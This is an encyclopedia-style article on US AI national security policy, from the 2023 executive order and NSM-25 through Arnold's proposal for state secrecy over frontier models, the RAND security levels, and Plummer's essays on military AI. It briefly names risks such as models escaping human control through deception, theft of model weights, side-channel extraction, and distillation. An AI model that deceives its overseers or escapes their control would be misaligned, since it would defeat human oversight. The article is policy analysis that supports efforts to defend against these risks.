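# War on the Rocks on the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI and White House policy

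## The 2023 executive order and the 2024 memorandum

War on the Rocks is an American online magazine of commentary on strategy, defense and foreign affairs. Its contributors debate, among other subjects, how the White House directs the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in national security. That policy starts from two documents of Joe Biden's presidency. Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, dealt with AI across the federal government and called for a separate memorandum on national security. Biden signed that memorandum, NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025, and in June 2026 he replaced the memorandum with his own, NSPM-11, as The Next Web reported in *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

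Ryan Evans, who had worked as a civilian for the US Army in Afghanistan, founded War on the Rocks as a podcast series before it became a magazine. Evans (2013), in *War on the Rocks Thanks Veterans*, wrote that he had grown tired of opinion pieces about war by people who did not know the subject, and he gave veterans a central place among the writers and editors. The site's slogan is "For insiders. By insiders." Its technology section, Cogs of War, is much newer. When launching it in June, War on the Rocks (2025) complained that newsletter roundups and self-congratulation dominated the discussion of defense technology. The section's partner is Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does much of its business with the US government. War on the Rocks' *Contribute to Cogs of War* invites technologists, investors, policymakers, civil servants, service members and analysts to write. Such people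 know the procurement system from the inside, and some of them have a stake in it.

### Executive Order 14110

Much of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) concerned civilian matters such as consumer protection, employment and civil rights. Its strongest provision for defense required companies that build very large models to report to the government. Biden made the requirement binding by basing it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A company that was training a "dual-use foundation model", or planned to, had to report what training was under way and who held the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to report how it protected the training and the weights from intruders, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its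 flaws.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department settled on technical criteria, a simpler test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running continuously at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6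 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the general threshold for models.

Within a month, Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) described a security risk in these reports. They would give the government a database of where the big computing clusters were and how companies defended their models, and foreign intelligence services would badly want it. The paper proposed designing the reporting on the assumption that an adversary would one day read whatever the government stored. That supports collecting less detail and guarding it better. Some reporting is still justified, since officials can hardly help protect the most capable models if they don't know who holds them.

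Section 4.3 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to plan, run and complete a pilot project using AI tools, including large language models, to help find and repair vulnerabilities in national security systems, which are the government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. The Secretary of Homeland Security had the same task for other government systems. Both then had to report to the national security adviser on the flaws they had found and fixed. The order had the Pentagon test, for defense, much the same capability that its definitions listed as a danger when used by attackers.

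Some of the order's other guidelines did not cover national security systems, so section 4.8 required a memorandum to address that gap. The national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy were to oversee the drafting and give the president a proposal within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. The memorandum was to give guidance on the continued adoption of AI for national security, including specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and to direct further action against adversaries' use of AI.

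Early reactions were mostly favorable but somewhat tentative. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called the order a significant step forward for AI safety (CNAS, 2023). In the Atlantic Council's *Experts react*, Trisha Ray welcomed the planned memorandum because the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons left out uses away from the battlefield, such as law enforcement and border control, though she thought the memorandum would only partly fill that gap. Klon Kitchen of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies said in Breaking Defense's *White House AI exec order raises questions on future of DoD innovation* (2023) that the order's effect would depend on how departments interpreted it and wrote their own rules. The effect of the memorandum issued a year later also depended on how departments interpreted it and wrote their rules.

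### What NSM-25 contained

The memorandum's premise, according to a White House fact sheet (2024), was that advances at the frontier of AI would soon have significant effects on national security and foreign policy. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the nearly 40-page memorandum as by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines a frontier model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", as judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capability. The definition gives no figure for computing power and does not mention danger. A model drops out of the category once newer ones overtake it, even if it can still help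 someone write malicious software. The memorandum kept the older term, dual-use foundation model, for the passages about harmful capabilities.

Biden considered it almost certain that other states aimed to obtain American AI and use it for their own ends. To counter foreign spying, he directed the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to review the country's intelligence priorities, so that the agencies would get better at spotting threats to AI developers and related industries such as chipmaking. ODNI also had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. The committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or to "critical technical artifacts", which include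 model weights. The section on foreign threats assigned these tasks to agencies and set no security standard for the companies that held the weights, though it allowed the government to assist them where necessary.

NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary tests before and after a model's release. The Commerce Department had set up AISI about a year earlier inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. AISI's first assignment under the memorandum was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. Testers would check whether the models could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the making of other models that could do these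 things. AISI would send the results and any suggested fixes to the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies.

The institute also had to write guidance for developers on measuring such capabilities and checking whether safeguards worked, recommend benchmarks for general ability, and report to the president every year. If any agency concluded that a dual-use model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would take that finding to the model's developer. It could not block a release, and the instruction to run the first tests was "subject to private sector cooperation".

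Other agencies were to handle classified testing. The National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center, was to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of whether a model could accelerate cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which looks after the nuclear stockpile, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. Such a division is practical because a tester who does not know the secret facts of weapon design cannot tell whether a model's answer about them is correct. The Energy Department was to test models as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning to bring out more of their ability. It had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right classification level. Plans for classified work on chemical and biological threats were less advanced, with a roadmap and a pilot project still to come. Every agency that tested models for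 safety had to give AISI its results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

The provisions on adoption were broader and looser. The Defense Department and ODNI had to form a working group on buying AI, which had to recommend changes to the federal purchasing rules. Its aims included faster acquisition, simpler procedures for companies without experienced contracting teams, objective measures of safety and security, and sharing of AI systems between agencies. The council that maintains the purchasing rules then had to "consider proposing" amendments, so no change was guaranteed. Other orders did not depend on new regulations. Agencies were to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems, revise their hiring policies to attract technical staff, and consolidate purchases of general-purpose models so that several agencies could use the same one. The Defense Department also had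 to study joint development with allies.

Counted from the day of signature, the main deadlines fell on these dates:

| Due | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 | Defense Department, ODNI | Form the working group on AI procurement |
| 22 January 2025 | National Security Council staff, ODNI | Review intelligence priorities for threats to US AI |
| 21 February 2025 | NSA; Energy Department | Develop rapid tests for cyber risks; seek to develop them for nuclear risks |
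| 22 April 2025 | AISI | Pursue tests of two frontier models before release; issue guidance to developers |
| 22 April 2025 | ODNI | Identify critical points in the AI supply chain |
| 22 May 2025 | Procurement working group | Recommend changes to purchasing rules |
| 21 July 2025 | AISI; Energy Department | Send the president first reports on test results |

### The companion framework

A second document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the rules for the government's own conduct. It sorted uses of AI in national security systems by risk. It prohibited some uses and classed others as "high-impact", which meant an agency could go ahead after taking certain precautions.

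The framework prohibited agencies from letting AI make the final determination of a person's immigration status, but treated AI that significantly influenced that determination as presumptively high-impact. An officer could therefore consult a system's output on an asylum claim but had to make the decision. This partly addressed the gap that Ray had pointed to in 2023. The press paid more attention to the prohibition on removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, treated that prohibition as a restatement of existing policy. The Pentagon's separate directive continued to govern autonomous weapons.

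Before a high-impact use of AI, an agency had to write down the purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and abandon the plan if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It also had to check data quality, test the system in realistic conditions, train the operators and make specific people accountable for decisions. It then had to monitor the system regularly. Agencies had 180 days to begin following these practices for both new and existing systems.

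### How testing was to help adoption

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the safeguards as a way to speed up AI adoption. In a speech at National Defense University, he warned that if the United States did not deploy AI faster, "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead", according to GovCIO Media's *New White House Memo Directs National Security Agencies on AI*. His reasoning, quoted in GZERO Media's *Can the US defense industry harness AI power while mitigating risks?*, was that "Uncertainty breeds caution". An official who must approve a system has good reason to wait if they do not know whether it is reliable or whether its use is permitted. Test results and a published list of prohibited uses remove those doubts. Agencies also had to monitor high-impact systems and record incidents, so later buyers could learn from earlier use.

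The memorandum made this link weaker than the slogan suggests. AISI tested whether a model could help someone do harm. Section 3.3 expressly kept the institute out of judging whether a model was suitable for the government's own national security work, which remained the job of the agency that wanted to use it. A model that refuses to help with a nerve agent may still misread a satellite photograph. An agency could save some effort by reading AISI's findings, but it still had to run its own trials, and for high-impact uses the framework added paperwork before approval. The White House offered no measurements of whether clearer rules would save more time than the extra steps took.

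### Objections and replies

The framework left agencies largely to police themselves. Each agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system for up to a year, and renew the waiver, by finding in writing that compliance would increase certain risks or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The same officer was responsible for promoting AI within the agency and removing barriers to its use, and either chaired the agency's AI governance board or chose its chair. The White House also named the Chief AI Officer among those who could carry out the independent evaluation of a high-impact system.

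The officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers, had to consult the agency's privacy officials or other relevant officials, and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. Privacy and civil liberties officers had to include waivers in their annual reports under a 2007 law, which also provides for reporting to Congress. These rules are real checks on a careless official, but they are much weaker against an administration that wants the waivers, because the people receiving the three-day notices work for the same president, the public would see only the total number of waivers, and the framework gave nobody a right to sue.

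Funding was the second weakness. NSM-25 was "subject to the availability of appropriations", and a president cannot appropriate funds by memorandum. The 2023 order had the same limit, since it directed agencies to act within their existing resources and authorities, according to the Belfer Center. Two weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) noted that AISI had neither funds to match its responsibilities nor formal authorization from Congress. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) described the memorandum as formally authorizing the institute's role as the main contact for developers, but the next president could withdraw that authorization. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Recommendations* called NIST chronically underfunded and urged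 Congress to grant the $47.7 million the agency had requested for AI work in fiscal year 2025.

AISI was nevertheless already testing models. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart published a report on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, discusses that report. The tests showed that a small institute could evaluate a leading model when the developer cooperated, but they are weak evidence that it could do so for every important release while also writing the guidance, the benchmarks and the annual reports.

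Some critics disliked the direction of the policy more than its funding. Before the memorandum appeared, Keegan McBride argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* (2024) that a standards body that evaluates particular products invites pressure over the results and risks its scientific reputation. Voluntary testing partly answers this concern because no license depended on the outcome, but companies would still care that a bad result would reach the White House. Jack Corrigan complained in a DefenseScoop article, summarized in CSET's *America goes all-in on Big AI* (2024), that the emphasis on frontier models from the largest technology firms could stifle other kinds of AI and leave the government dependent on expensive systems. The procurement section did aim to let less experienced companies compete, but Corrigan read the priorities correctly, since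 most of the testing program and the plans for shared models concerned large general-purpose systems.

The most obvious problem was timing. Biden signed the memorandum twelve days before the 2024 presidential election, and Trump took office 88 days after the signing. Little was due from the agencies by then except the procurement working group, a coordination group of Chief AI Officers, and the officers and boards that the framework required. The 90-day tasks were due two days after Biden left office.

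An earlier signature would have been of limited help. Had Biden signed on 26 July 2024, the deadline for the draft to reach him, the NSA and the Energy Department would have had to develop their tests by late November. AISI's 180-day deadline for the two frontier models would have fallen on 22 January 2025, still two days after Biden left office. Classified testing programs take months to build under any president, and a national security memorandum stays in force until a president rescinds it. NSM-25 remained in force under the next administration for more than sixteen months after the order that had required it was revoked.

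## The 2025 change of policy and the case for guarding frontier models

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements for companies training very large models. Three days later he ordered his staff to review everything agencies had done under that order and to write an AI action plan within 180 days. He left NSM-25 and its instructions to agencies in force throughout 2025, even though it was an obvious candidate for that review and he had rejected the policy behind it.

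The AI Safety Institute also survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The duties listed in the statement were less of a break with the past, and CAISI stayed inside NIST as industry's main contact for voluntary tests. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) also reported that the emphasis shifted toward commercial potential while testing and guidance continued.

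CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick's list left out NSM-25's tests for autonomous malicious acts and for automating the making of other dangerous models, though the words "such as" let CAISI continue them. Lutnick also directed the center to assess foreign systems, including searching them for back doors, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In April 2026 the center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, according to NIST. The center has since changed its name again. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". The center's NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence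 (CAISSI)*.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It recommended that the Pentagon set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, list the work to automate first, and make agreements giving the military priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. The plan combined this push for adoption with light regulation of AI companies. It also called for technical standards for high-security data centers to serve the military and the intelligence agencies. It told officials to work with developers on protecting their research from hackers and insiders, but it put no security duty on private laboratories.

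### Arnold's proposal

Two weeks later Cogs of War published an objection from Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University. Arnold had written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) he argued for more secrecy. He thought Chinese intelligence services were very likely spying on the leading American laboratories. He feared that China, through its own research or through theft and sabotage, would be first to develop advanced artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and would gain military and economic superiority from it. Arnold thought work on secure data centers and supply chains had to start at once, because they take years to build while models improve within months.

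As evidence of spying, Arnold cited Christopher Wray, the former FBI director, who said the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence investigation "every 12 hours". He also cited the indictment of a Chinese national for an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google. Arnold complained that in such cases the authorities catch spies only after they have got in. Wray's figure shows the scale of Chinese espionage, but because it covers far more than AI, it is weak evidence of how often that espionage succeeds against AI laboratories.

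Arnold relied on *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the company Gladstone AI. Citing it, he wrote that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze a data center, that Chinese-made parts offered openings for spying and sabotage, and that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to model weights and architectures (the models' designs). He also repeated its account of an attack that reconstructed a small model's architecture from the power its hardware consumed.

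Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed a federal rule requiring laboratories to disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold thought this a reasonable compromise for a Congress wary of regulation, but he objected that disclosure cannot stop a foreign intelligence service. He thought the laboratories had become strategic sites, closer to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs than to drug companies. He is right that publishing a safety evaluation does not protect a server, but this is a weak reason to reject Amodei's rule, and Arnold's own plan makes transparency mandatory for part of the industry.

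That plan would divide models by risk:

| Tier | Openness and testing | Secrecy and security |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Minimal public disclosure, perhaps enough for civil society groups to monitor | No requirements |
| Intermediate risk | Mandatory transparency and safety evaluations | State-enforced secrecy for the most sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms |
| High risk | Government audits of data centers | Models and the methods for building them become state secrets; staff need federal vetting, clearances and continuous security training |

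A White House task force of laboratory executives, independent computer scientists and national security officials would decide where each tier begins. Arnold suggested four factors: autonomous decision-making, strategic planning, dual-use potential, and how firmly a system keeps to its goals when someone tries to divert it. He offered no measurements or cut-offs. An AI agent that books flights makes decisions autonomously, so the task force would have to decide how much autonomy, and over which decisions, puts a model in the top tier.

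Arnold's wish to protect the methods for building a model, as well as the model itself, also creates a timing problem, because testers can measure most of these abilities only once the model exists. By the time a model proved to be high-risk, its developers might have discussed those methods for months on ordinary laptops. The government would therefore have to classify some research based on a forecast of what it might produce.

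### A model in the top tier

Suppose a company trains a model that can plan and carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, and the task force puts it in the top tier. Arnold names the duties that would follow but gives little detail. Research at RAND, a policy research organization, helps to supply it. A 2024 RAND report on model weights defined five levels of security by the attacker each should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scale to research secrets. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking services, and level 5 most of their top-priority operations. The scale describes what protection would require but does not recommend a level for any particular company.

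The company's existing data center would probably be inadequate. Level 5 would require keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, disabling most communication in the hardware, and inspecting the machines regularly. The building would need shielding against electronic signals that leak from equipment. A security expert told Harris and Harris that even level 4 would take at least one and a half to two years to reach, and that level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings. A model confined to an isolated network also cannot answer customers over the internet. Arnold does not say whether a company could keep selling a high-risk model, although that would determine whether anyone had a commercial reason to build one.

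Staff would need clearances and would face new restrictions. The level 4 measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list include strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships, screening when leaving the workspace, and remote work only from approved places. Level 5 bans remote work on the protected research and adds on-site living quarters. Nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive projects, which would be awkward in a field where researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

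Requiring clearances would also make staffing harder. A senior researcher at one laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were foreign-born, and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. Some of the foreign-born will be American citizens, but many of the others could not get an ordinary clearance. Harris and Harris suggest expanding the limited access that US national laboratories already grant to some foreign staff.

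The company would largely stop publishing. Level 4 already requires it to review papers and social media posts before they appear. Arnold goes further, since the company would need the government's permission to present, in a journal or at a conference, a training method that counted as a state secret. It could still publish work on its low-risk models, provided someone with a clearance had checked that the secret model did not use the same method.

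### How strong the Gladstone evidence is

Harris and Harris spent a year on their investigation, interviewed more than 100 specialists, and visited a data center with former special forces operators. Most of the interviewees are anonymous and the published version blacks out many technical details, so readers have to take much of what it reports on trust.

The $20,000 figure for the attack is one former operator's estimate. The attack would destroy a key component of a data center worth about $2 billion, and the center's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. The weakness is serious, but the attack is sabotage and would not give China any model weights. Arnold left out that Harris and Harris call the flaw easy to fix, because simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

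Arnold also went further than his source on eavesdropping. The demonstration using power consumption recovered the architecture of a small model, which is much less than recovering the weights of a large one. He then wrote that "much stronger" methods using electromagnetic or sound signals were available. Harris and Harris judged it only "plausible" that some states could steal weights this way under certain conditions.

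Their most serious claim is that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading laboratories. They adopted this assessment from a former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence. It may well be right, but they do not document a theft of weights from any particular laboratory. A former OpenAI researcher told them more specifically about one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. By the researcher's account, management knew of both flaws and left them unrepaired for months. One person's testimony cannot establish the state of a whole industry, but it points to ordinary negligence, which an attacker could exploit without secret technology.

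The later RAND work supports that reading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked security specialists to rate 44 ways of stealing research secrets. The specialists thought even amateurs could carry out several of them, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and approaching former employees. They worried most about people, including staff who reveal information in casual conversation. The ratings are expert judgments and do not count actual thefts, but they make Arnold's general claim of weak security more credible. They support his rules for staff more strongly than his examples of exotic eavesdropping.

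China can also exploit American frontier models without spies, through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese companies were distilling these models on an industrial scale. Anyone who can ask a model enough questions can try it, so a fortified data center does little to protect a model that is sold to the public.

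### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Arnold calls his proposals "not radical" because the United States already guards nuclear facilities and cyberweapons this closely. The comparison of stakes is reasonable if the models become as powerful as he expects, but the law does not treat AI like nuclear facilities or cyberweapons. In June 2026, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* noted that the data center industry still lacked even a designation as critical infrastructure, which would have triggered federal coordination of its protection.

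Nuclear secrecy also has an unusual legal basis. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about weapon design no matter who produced it, whereas ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Arnold's new system would have to cover research that companies fund themselves. A task force could not bring that about alone, and it would probably take an act of Congress.

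The comparison with nuclear material works better for model weights than for ideas. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and hard to move. Weights are easy to copy, but the files run to terabytes, so they are impossible to memorize and hard to send out unnoticed. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls them "uniquely defensible" for that reason. Research insights lack this protection. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some ideas could make training ten times more efficient and would fit into a ten-minute conversation.

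AI secrets also become outdated faster than bomb designs. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a rival could match today's model two years from now with an eighth of the computing power, without stealing anything. The expert quoted earlier thought level 4 security would take about two years to build. Much of the past progress came from published research, so secrecy might slow the trend. Even so, guarding a model preserves an advantage only for a limited time, and the sensible amount to spend on guarding it depends on how long the advantage lasts.

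### The price of secrecy and the case for light regulation

Lutnick thought that rules made in the name of security had held innovators back. The Action Plan argued that AI was too important to smother in bureaucracy this early. Arnold gave a fair summary of the rest of the case, which was that companies already want to avoid technical catastrophes and Chinese domination, and export controls on chips slow China down, so the best policy is to let American companies move faster than their rivals.

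The argument about speed is difficult for Arnold because he accepts that China might reach advanced AI through its own research. Better security does not prevent that, and any delay it causes makes that outcome more likely. Harris and Harris, who want much tighter security, concede that falling behind because of burdensome protocols would be as bad as falling behind because of theft. Openness has also helped American developers. Harris and Harris credit three techniques published by the Chinese company DeepSeek with a more than tenfold gain in computing efficiency, and American laboratories could read about them too.

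The argument about incentives is weaker. A company that loses its weights bears the commercial damage, but the whole country bears the damage to national security, so companies will tend to spend too little on protection. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris his guess was that executives expected at most a mild penalty for bad security but feared losing the race if they slowed down to improve it. This is a good reason for minimum standards or public money, but a weaker one for making research a state secret. Arnold proposes public money, describing security spending as a joint investment by the government, and would leave most AI development unregulated.

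Nobody has measured well how much the strictest rules would slow research. The specialists who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agreed that high security was expensive but disagreed about when it was worth the money. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought shielded buildings essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted it. Only one of the twenty workshop participants had expertise in AI research, so the people who would work under the restrictions had little say in the estimates. The lower levels are less controversial. Levels 1 and 2 mostly require good ordinary practice, and a normal company can still reach level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The government could press laboratories to reach level 3 now and help pay for the slow construction that level 4 requires, without first deciding which models should become secret.

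Secrecy would also keep out people who might find faults. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so it could not test a classified model in the ordinary way, and independent researchers could not test it at all. Employees would risk prosecution for telling a journalist about a danger. Harris and Harris learned much of what they know from insiders, some of whom complained that their laboratories would not let them speak to the government. Harris and Harris recommend strong protection for whistleblowers and direct contact between overseers and researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection as early as level 2, but Arnold's top tier provides no channel for whistleblowers or leakers.

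### What became of the bill

Arnold ended by endorsing the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act as "a critical first step". Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced it in the House in June 2025, as MeriTalk reported. One of them was John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the select committee on China, so concern about theft extended beyond opponents of light regulation.

The bill was much milder than Arnold's plan. AGORA's text of the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) required the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" on preventing the theft of advanced AI that would gravely threaten national security if stolen, such as systems that match human experts in cyberattacks or weapons science. The NSA had to say which levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly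 secure government environment. Its final report to Congress was due within 270 days. The bill expressly gave the government no new power to regulate. Arnold added that the playbook would need help from the FBI's counterintelligence division, which is responsible for stopping spies in the United States.

Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill in November 2025, according to FedScoop. Neither bill had become law on its own by early 2026, but Congress put the central task into the annual defense act of December 2025. The wording of AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) resembles the bills closely enough to suggest that Congress adapted them. The section requires the NSA to identify weaknesses that foreign states could exploit and to publish guidance against theft, in classified or unclassified form. Congress dropped the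 study of a government-run project, the deadlines and the reports to Congress. It also made consulting developers optional, though the House bill had required it.

Section 1513 of the same act has more force. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), it orders cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon adopts and makes them a condition of the relevant contracts. Laboratories will have to meet these standards to sell to the military, but can ignore them if they sell only to the public.

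## Who decides how the military uses AI

While Congress was still negotiating that defense act, Morgan Plummer warned that early choices about military AI would be hard to undo. Plummer is a former Army officer and Pentagon official who works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had lobbied for more money for NIST. In *Four AI Policy Choices Policymakers Can’t Afford to Get Wrong*, published in Cogs of War on 9 October, Plummer (2025) quoted the Air Force strategist John Boyd: "what is doctrine on day one becomes dogma forever after." Congress was arguing over individual programs, but Plummer expected the act to set the direction of defense AI policy for a quarter of a century.

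His four questions were who defines "trustworthy" AI at the Pentagon, what AI is for outside war, whether it will improve the armed services or remake them, and who will hold power over it. By the end of December he had answered the first three in separate articles but had given only a few paragraphs to the question of power, which became the urgent one within two months.

The word "forever" is too strong for policy that a president can reverse, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110. The warning fits organizations and computer systems better, because they take years and a lot of money to rebuild.

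### Testers, operators or lawyers

Nearly everyone wants trustworthy military AI, Plummer observed, but the groups inside the Pentagon mean different things by it and would spend the money differently:

| Who defines trust | What they look for | What they would fund |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and testers | Resistance to tampering, such as poisoned training data | Laboratory tests, verification, secure development systems |
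| Operators | Reliability and ease of use in the field | Better interfaces, repeated field trials, data from tactical missions |
| Lawyers and policy officials | Explainable decisions, human control | Tools for explanation and oversight, systems that work with those of allies |

If the Army were buying software that picks out tanks in drone video, the testers would fund tests of whether an enemy could corrupt the training images. The operators would want trials with the radio link jammed, and the lawyers would want a record of why the software marked a particular vehicle.

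In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (2025), Plummer sided with the operators. He proposed testing whether a system works with poor communications, reduces the user's mental load, connects to other command post systems without an engineer's help, and fails gracefully. Under his plan, Congress would require a formal assessment of operators' trust before production or deployment. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer would report directly to the secretary of defense and act as a "trust arbiter" who could hold back programs that operators did not trust. Units in the field would also get money and authority to adapt AI themselves.

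Plummer is right that a system nobody uses is worthless, however many tests it has passed. But people can trust a machine that is wrong, and a soldier cannot tell whether someone has poisoned the training data. A month later, Plummer partly conceded this and in effect gave testers a veto after all. He wrote that no AI should enter a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) until an independent team had tried to break it.

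### Outside war, and inside the services

*Operating AI in the Gray Zone* (Plummer, 2025) dealt with hostile competition short of open war, such as influence operations, economic coercion and hacking. Plummer borrowed from the political theorist Michael Walzer the idea that each sphere of life has its own moral rules. People can easily move an AI model from one sphere to another, so software built to find enemy ships might end up being used to profile voters. He would prohibit deepfake campaigns, interference in other countries' democratic processes, and surveillance of civilians outside conflict zones. He would allow sanctions enforcement and predictions of an adversary's wartime decisions under audit, and would place few limits on early warning and the protection of infrastructure.

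The categories need work because detecting disinformation is on both the restricted and the permitted lists, and only the restricted uses would have to be auditable. Plummer wanted Trump to order the National Security Council staff to develop the scheme. They could have built on the framework issued with NSM-25, which was still in force and already prohibited some uses and put conditions on others.

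In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) advised waiting before reshaping the armed services. His main example was the Pentomic Army of the 1950s, when the Army reorganized into battle groups for a war with tactical nuclear weapons. It found the groups too small for prolonged combat and lost nearly a decade. Its later Future Combat Systems program spent tens of billions of dollars on unmanned formations that never matured. Plummer also described an AI test in which marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them.

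Plummer wanted Congress to pay for replacing the Pentagon's old computer systems and to require security certification for the AI the Pentagon buys. He wanted commanders to experiment with AI in the field but put off any reorganization. His examples all concern armies that moved too early, and none addresses his opponents' fear that an army could lose by waiting. Examples of unreliable AI also become outdated quickly. His advice about computer systems is sound whether or not the military should wait, since an AI-first military would need the new systems even sooner.

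### Buying, building or sharing

The government had a monopoly on nuclear technology at first and could shape how it spread. With AI, Plummer wrote in his first article, the government is a "taker" because a handful of companies train the frontier models. He saw three ways to respond. Relying on those companies would be fastest, but the military would depend on firms whose incentives differ from its own. Building models in-house would give the military control but would be slower, because the Pentagon lacks the talent, infrastructure and money to keep up. The middle option would be joint ventures, public-private laboratories or open-source frameworks for defense.

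He did not choose among them. The mixed arrangements are also hard to judge because he did not say who would hold the weights or approve changes to a model. If the company in a joint venture kept the weights and the power to approve changes, the Pentagon would depend on it almost as much as an ordinary customer does.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Its aim, according to Fattahi's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* (2026), was an "AI-first warfighting force". Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made a vendor's ability to meet that deadline a main criterion for purchases. He also judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", a phrase Rosen quotes in a March 2026 commentary for the University of Oxford. Alignment here means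 how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

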